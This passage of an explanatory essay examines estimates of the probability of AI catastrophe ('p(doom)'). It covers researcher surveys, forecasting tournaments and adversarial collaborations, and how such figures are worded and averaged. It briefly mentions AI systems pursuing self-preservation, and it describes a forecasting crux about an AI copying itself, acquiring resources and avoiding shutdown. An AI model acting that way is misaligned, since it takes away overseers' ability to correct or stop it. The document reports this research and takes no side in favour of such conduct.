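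In the table, forecasters as a whole lost less than 1% of their accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven well-chosen terms. But Friedman and colleagues in effect assumed that readers translate each term into exactly the right figure, which neither Kent's colleagues nor Budescu's participants could do. Vague words therefore probably lose more accuracy in real conversation than the table suggests. Nobody in the tournament forecast in words, so the study measures only the loss from rounding, not any effect of using words.

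The results for small probabilities are the most relevant to p(doom). Rounding to seven equal categories puts 1% and 10% in the lowest one (0–14%) and turns both into about 7%. This made superforecasters' scores in that category 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median score improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic scoring rule. Most forecasters' fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore seem to have contained little information, even on questions that would be answered soon.

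The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the answer was known, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts over several years. The study is good evidence that numerical probabilities for complicated political events aren't always arbitrary, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 10% chance.

### Four misreadings of a statement about AI

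None of these experiments used statements about AI catastrophe, so applying them to p(doom) takes some guesswork. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and she meant the figure as a hopeful one.

Someone who heard only "optimist" would probably guess a much lower number, and someone who heard only "15%" might take her for a pessimist, since that is close to the odds of dying from one pull in Russian roulette. A listener who hears both learns what she counts as optimism. Budescu's participants similarly did best when they had both a word and a number.

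A listener may still mistake Khan's rough credence for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people have a strong bias towards seeing numerical risk estimates as more valid than verbal ones, but they don't test this. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, which partly test the remedy, suggest that saying "around 15%" wouldn't have helped Khan much, while a range might have made the figure seem less certain. The idea that people take a p(doom) for a measurement is still an inference from research on other subjects.

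Listeners may also take a high probability as a sign that the speaker is confident in the estimate, although Khan could hold her 15% firmly or loosely. Professionals confuse likelihood with confidence too. Friedman and colleagues point to an American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, which listed standard terms for likelihood but used none of them in its key judgments. Instead, it said that the CIA and FBI had "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump. A reader could easily mistake these confidence levels for statements of likelihood.

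Gaertig and Simmons tested part of this misreading and found that people preferred advice with higher probabilities. We can only infer from this that someone with a p(doom) of 90% would seem more expert than Khan. Her figure of 15% also implies an 85% chance of no catastrophe, and she might have sounded more confident and more optimistic if she had put it that way.

The phrase "there is no evidence" can mislead in a different way. Khan could have said "there is no evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe", meaning that nobody has observed anything that settles the question, and still have had a credence of 15%. Many listeners would probably have concluded that she thought a catastrophe very unlikely. None of the experiments above tests this, but Kent noticed a similar problem with "possible". He wanted analysts to use the word only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and admitted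 that in ordinary speech it often means a low probability, below 20%, 30% or 40%. A speaker can prevent the confusion by adding "and I don't think that makes it unlikely".

If Khan had refused to give a number, listeners might have thought she was being evasive. This is also an inference, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Advisors who said "I am not sure, but" before giving a forecast looked worse for it. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which officials gave a range for an environmental health risk. Across those studies, 25–49% of participants saw the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Two psychologists who study how children learn whom to trust wrote in Big Think that people in many cases trust someone who is willing to say "I don't know". A flat refusal differs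 from all of these, and the speaker's reason for it may matter more than the refusal itself. If the speaker says "I don't know of any method that could produce that number", for example, listeners can at least dispute that claim.

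## Surveys: what researchers answer when asked for a number

A survey gets numbers from people who might never volunteer one, but it misses everyone who declines to take part. This is a bigger problem than usual for surveys about p(doom), because people who think such numbers are worthless have an extra reason to decline.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 it asked people who publish at leading AI conferences for their predictions about AI.

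### Four wordings

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, or 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Nearly everyone answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes. They also got one of three questions, picked at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which the table shortens to "doom".

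| Chance of what? | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause doom | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes doom | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause doom within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

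The second median is twice the first, although losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause doom and so shouldn't be the more probable of the two. Much of the gap comes from rounding. In the first row, 47% of people gave 10% or more and the median was still 5%, so at most about 3% can have given a figure between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in between, the median stays at 5% until half the group gives 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. The share giving 10% or more differs by only four percentage points between the two groups (47% against 51%), which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

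The last question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the question in the first row, even though the assumption should raise the risk, if it has any effect. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to disaster when they must also assign probabilities to the alternatives.

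Grace and colleagues also cite a much larger wording effect among members of the public. Other researchers had asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, we could learn very little from a median of 5%.

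In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that someone who really believes the probability is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so have probably come across other small probabilities, give similar or slightly higher answers. Both points are reasonable, but the obvious test is to show AI researchers the lightning example.

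The wording can also change after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and corrected it after criticism. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario may be almost certain that it won't happen.

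### The median that doubled

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

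On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the doom question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

Researchers do seem to have become somewhat more worried since 2023, but by an amount closer to the change in the mean than to the doubling of the median. In 2023, about 47% of respondents across the same three versions already gave 10% or more. When a few more in every hundred did so, the median jumped to 10% because few answers lay in between. The headline "AI researchers' estimate of doom has doubled" would therefore be true of the median but misleading about researchers.

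According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the sample draws on. The answers were also 21 months old when they came out.

### The people who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If 47% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance of doom, that is 7% of everyone contacted. From the response rate alone, the true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 85% would have given 10% or more, to 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range takes further evidence.

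AI Impacts has quite a lot of evidence that its survey didn't mainly attract people worried about AI risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents, so people had a reason to take part even if risk didn't interest them. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have been safety researchers. The best check is the median among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. It was 5%, the same as the overall median, so people with a strong interest in the subject can't have produced the result.

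Women responded at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher estimates of doom. These biases shift the results in different directions, and AI Impacts thinks they are small.

All this is good evidence that worried researchers didn't dominate the survey, but weaker evidence about researchers who object to the numbers themselves. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined, and only twelve people used it, too few to show how common any reason was. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including "long-term" risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

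In the 2023 survey, at least 95% of respondents answered each type of question about extinction. Either few AI researchers object strongly to giving a number, or those who do left without answering anything, as about 15% of people who looked at the questions did. Respondents who gave a number might still not defend it in print.

### A mean three times the median

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the raw answers to the general question from 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which explains how the mean could be 16.2% when the median was 5%.

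An invented panel of ten people has almost the same mean and median:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The last two people's answers make up almost three quarters of the total, and without them the mean would be 5.5%.

A journalist can therefore truthfully write either that the typical AI researcher puts the chance of doom at 5% or that AI researchers put it at 16% on average. The median describes a typical respondent. Someone who trusts every respondent equally would use the mean as their own probability, and a policymaker who ignores it in favor of the median is in effect assuming that the most worried people are wrong. But the mean is also easier to distort. A careless respondent who really thinks 5% can lower the total of all answers by only 5 points, by writing 0%, but can raise it by 85 points by writing 90%.

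Reporting the share of researchers who gave at least a certain probability avoids most of this. "About half gave 10% or more, and about a quarter gave 25% or more" takes no longer to say than an average, and it shows that researchers disagree.

### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Although the title mentions P(doom), the paper reports agreement with statements and gives no probabilities.

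Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea, central to many arguments about AI risk, that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

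Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His data support this only modestly. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program on AI safety, so they were likely to know the terms and to be worried, which alone would produce some correlation. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views.

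His results also show how imprecisely an agreement scale measures opinion. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a reader who saw only one of the answers would get the wrong idea.

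A live event had more effect than Field's reading passages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the study and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event, choosing among seven ranges for the probability of doom.

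| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |

The median moved by 20 points and the mean by about 6, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. As with the AI Impacts surveys, a coarse scale turned a small shift in answers into a large shift in the median. Those who changed their answer were mostly newer to the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

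This audience started at 50%, ten times the median of the AI researchers in 2023, partly because people chose to attend a talk about a book with that title. The question also differed, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. Five of the seven answer ranges lay above 20%, which may have suggested to people that high answers were normal. The survey therefore doesn't show what the public thinks. It is better evidence that newcomers change their estimates easily, since many did so after about an hour. They also reported feeling more confident afterwards.

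### Twenty-four catastrophes

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. These experts gave probabilities for several levels of harm from each of 24 risks over the following five years.

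The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. Their estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Even with practical precautions, they thought every risk would have more than a 5% chance.

None of these estimates is a p(doom), because a catastrophe in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that an expert may have concentrated on one type of harm.

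The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, even with the precautions. The risks overlap, since one AI-designed virus could count under several of them, so the implied total is lower. But the study doesn't show how much lower, or whether the experts would accept a total near 71%. Its figures are more useful for ranking the risks, which was the study's purpose. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

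### Does an average of guesses gain authority?

With 1,321 answers spread as widely as Kauk found, the margin of error on the mean of 16.2% is only about 1.2 percentage points. This margin applies to the average answer AI researchers would give, assuming the respondents are typical. It doesn't measure how close 16.2% is to the actual chance of doom, and surveying ten times as many researchers wouldn't either.

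An average can be more accurate than the individual guesses behind it. If a crowd guesses how many sweets are in a jar, some people guess too high and others too low, and many of the errors cancel out. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility and leave open how far it applies to their survey. One reason for doubt is that AI researchers' guesses aren't independent, and averaging doesn't remove an error they share. Another is that we know the method works for jars because someone can count the sweets afterwards, and we can't yet check estimates of AI risk that way.

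The respondents' other answers also give reason to doubt their forecasts. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why the answers to two such similar questions differ by 69 years, and they think large framing effects suggest that even the combined answers may be unreliable.

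An average can still gain authority by being repeated. In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls, and warns that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". A chatbot's answer may therefore not be an independent second opinion for someone who has read about a survey.

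### How far concern extends

Grace accepts that her respondents' guesses are probably not a reliable forecast. Her main defence of the surveys is that they disprove a claim people often used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that claim were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax.

Across the three versions of the doom question in 2023, about 1,200 published AI researchers gave a probability of 10% or more. Even if their numbers are guesses with no value as measurements, the answers show that these researchers don't consider the danger negligible. That holds whatever the 85% who didn't respond think.

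Surveys can also ask for answers in words. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about whether AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% not plausible at all. These answers also show that concern is common, but "somewhat plausible" is as open to interpretation as Kent's "serious possibility". Numerical answers at least let a reader count how many respondents gave a probability above a chosen level.

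How widespread the concern looks still depends on whether the survey mentions it. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. (This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate according to AI Impacts.) The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that doom has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

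It is also unclear which outcomes the respondents were worried about. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to count outcomes in which people survive but humanity effectively loses control of its future. Grace says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, and that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

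The estimates of doom also do not produce agreement on what to do. In 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster and slower progress each got 34% of the answers.

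## Tournaments: what happens when forecasters argue and are scored

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys worked alone and faced no penalty for a careless answer. In 2022 Philip Tetlock and other researchers tried to fix both problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they brought together experts on the risks and superforecasters, who had earned their good records on short-range questions.

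### Five months and four stages

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Only 32 of the experts specialized in AI. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general. The organizers advertised on blogs and Twitter, wrote to laboratories and university departments, and chose from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields.

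From June to October the participants worked through 59 questions, many of them in several parts. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters and compared reasons. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's written summary of the arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

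The organizers offered prizes for persuasion as well as accuracy. They wanted written arguments that would improve other people's forecasts, so anyone who withheld a good argument gave up a chance to win money.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

For questions about the next few years, the organizers could wait and compare each forecast with what happened. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. An organizer divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and awards bigger prizes for closer predictions.

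It isn't obvious why this should produce honest work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three write 0, they win without doing any work, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modeling, they have to do it too to match that person's answer. Everyone who does the modeling must also expect the others who do it to reach the same answer.

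Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people scored on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it makes forecasts about extinction accurate, because people who work hard on that question still reach very different answers.

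The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. A forecaster who has read an obscure article can expect to score better by ignoring it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But however large the teams are, if both groups say 3% when the evidence supports 30%, the prize goes to whoever says 3%.

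In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They could therefore state an unusual opinion without losing money, though they had no direct financial reason to get it right. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what the two groups would say, and in both groups the best predictors tended to give lower chances of extinction. The most accurate fifth of superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

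The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring does not show that the low estimates are more likely to be right, because it came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years comparing forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people who were strongly convinced of the long-range risk from AI overestimated other people's forecasts of it. That error would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not AI is dangerous.

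### The answers, and how little they moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The groups overlapped, since at least a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates below the superforecasters' median.

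| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The disagreement shrinks with time if measured as a ratio, which falls from 200 to 8, but grows if measured as a difference, which rises from 0.02 percentage points to more than 2.5.

This question is narrower than most versions of p(doom) because it excludes futures in which AI permanently takes control but leaves people alive. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and an AI might have little reason to hunt them down. That supports a low figure for extinction, but it has almost no bearing on the chance of losing control.

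After months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people seek support for their existing views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after 2030. A superforecaster who says 0.01% for 2100 is also as safe from embarrassment as an expert who says 30%.

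Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. Some said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and was putting in less effort. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One superforecaster would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements than on 59 questions, and many of his colleagues thought recent progress in AI was the usual hype. Another participant recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans will ever live in the future. The organizers' reading list may also have influenced people, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, because both had the same list. It included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. The experts ended up at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

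The gap mattered less when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks, because both groups gave AI the largest share.

### A factor of 100 billion

Half of the superforecasters gave answers between 0% and 0.38%. These answers are spread widely on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, but on an ordinary chart they sit so close together that the forecasters appear to agree. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question for 2100, the highest figure was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave much lower ones. For 2030, even the AI experts' answers spanned about ten steps on the logarithmic scale.

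Some people answered exactly zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. They may have meant that extinction was impossible or rounded down from something small. An analyst can plot the zeros at an arbitrary tiny value, such as one in a quadrillion, or leave them out, which makes the group look more united than it is. The choice can greatly change an average. For example, five hypothetical people might answer 0%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 1% and 10%.

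| What the analyst does with the zero | Median | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Replaces it with one in a million | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.083% |
| Replaces it with one in a quadrillion | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.0013% |

The geometric mean, which Bates used for his headline figure of 1.6%, changes by a factor of 63 depending on which tiny number the analyst picks, while the other two averages barely change.

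The logarithmic scale can also mislead, because it puts one in a trillion as far from one in a billion as 0.1% is from 100%. Almost no policy depends on whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so much of the factor of 100 billion matters little for policy. The disagreement that does matter is between some superforecasters, who gave less than one in a thousand, and some AI experts, who thought extinction nearly certain.

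### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a project that people on opposite sides of a question carry out together. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts were found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

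Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
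| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

(Lohn used the starting figures to show that a 250-fold gap could reflect different amounts of ignorance.) Even the concerned group's five-point drop had little to do with the skeptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

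Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups understood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out a claim. The concerned group had begun its own summary with that claim, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

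The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for each side to show how strong a fairly good crux is.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
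| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

These figures are consistent, unlike those of Hickman's imaginary skeptic. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The two people in the example would remain far apart, since her estimate would still be 6.2% after the best news and his would be only 3.37% after the worst.

One of the best cruxes in the study was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant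 only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Most cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group was waiting for news about alignment research, while the skeptics were watching for new lethal technologies and for AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from the near-term economic effects of AI, but each said it would learn a lot from finding out whether its own peers had changed their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague usually changes her mind for a reason, but it also means that a whole group can keep its view because each member is waiting for another to change first.

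Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They changed the period and the list of outcomes at once, so we can't tell which did more to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

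The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different habits of reasoning, as the concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and the skeptics generally didn't. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference may come less from temperament than from the position being defended, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who make them should worry if they can't persuade a group with good track records.

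"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading name for these people. Many thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

### Who has been right so far

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting the parts separately) were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025.

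| | Chance superforecasters gave to what happened | Chance experts gave to what happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where both groups underestimated progress, but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

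Neither did very well. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on those questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

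The superforecasters' mistake about AI is relevant to their extinction forecasts because doubt that advanced AI would arrive in time was one of their main reasons for giving low figures. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The conditional question covered extinction from any cause, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. By these figures, a superforecaster who now expects such AI by 2070 should be more worried than in 2022, but would still give a much lower probability than the experts.

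The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that skill at predicting AI milestones wouldn't carry over to predicting extinction. This result doesn't support the claim that it does, but it doesn't prove them right either. With only 38 questions, luck may account for much of the difference between forecasters, and a noisy measure of skill will correlate weakly with almost anything.

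More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such answers may show who understands AI progress better, but the question about extinction will stay open for decades, and even then the outcome may do little to show whose forecasts were better. If humanity survives to 2100, a superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given a 99.62% chance to what happened, and someone who put it at 3% will have given it 97%. The result would favor the superforecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

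In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for tournaments. They concede that the gains in knowledge may be small and may extend only one to five years ahead, but argue that better planning over even that period could save a very large number of lives.

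## Track records: prediction logs, scoring and bets

A forecaster doesn't need a tournament to build up a record. Anyone can write down a probability and a date, wait, and compare the forecast with what happened. This gives people who state numbers a reply to the charge that they are only guessing: a listener can log a number, grade it and bet against it, but can do none of this with "a real possibility". Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, sums up a disagreement about AI in a few sentences, dismisses his own summary as "vague poetry", and then gives the literal wording of the bet. (Bryan Caplan is an economist known for betting publicly on his opinions.)

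The reply works only if the event is defined as precisely as the number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought made the question nearly useless for policy. A p(doom) with no date and no definition of doom covers something important, but nobody could grade it.

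### Two ways to grade a forecast

Friedman and colleagues graded forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better on both measures. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

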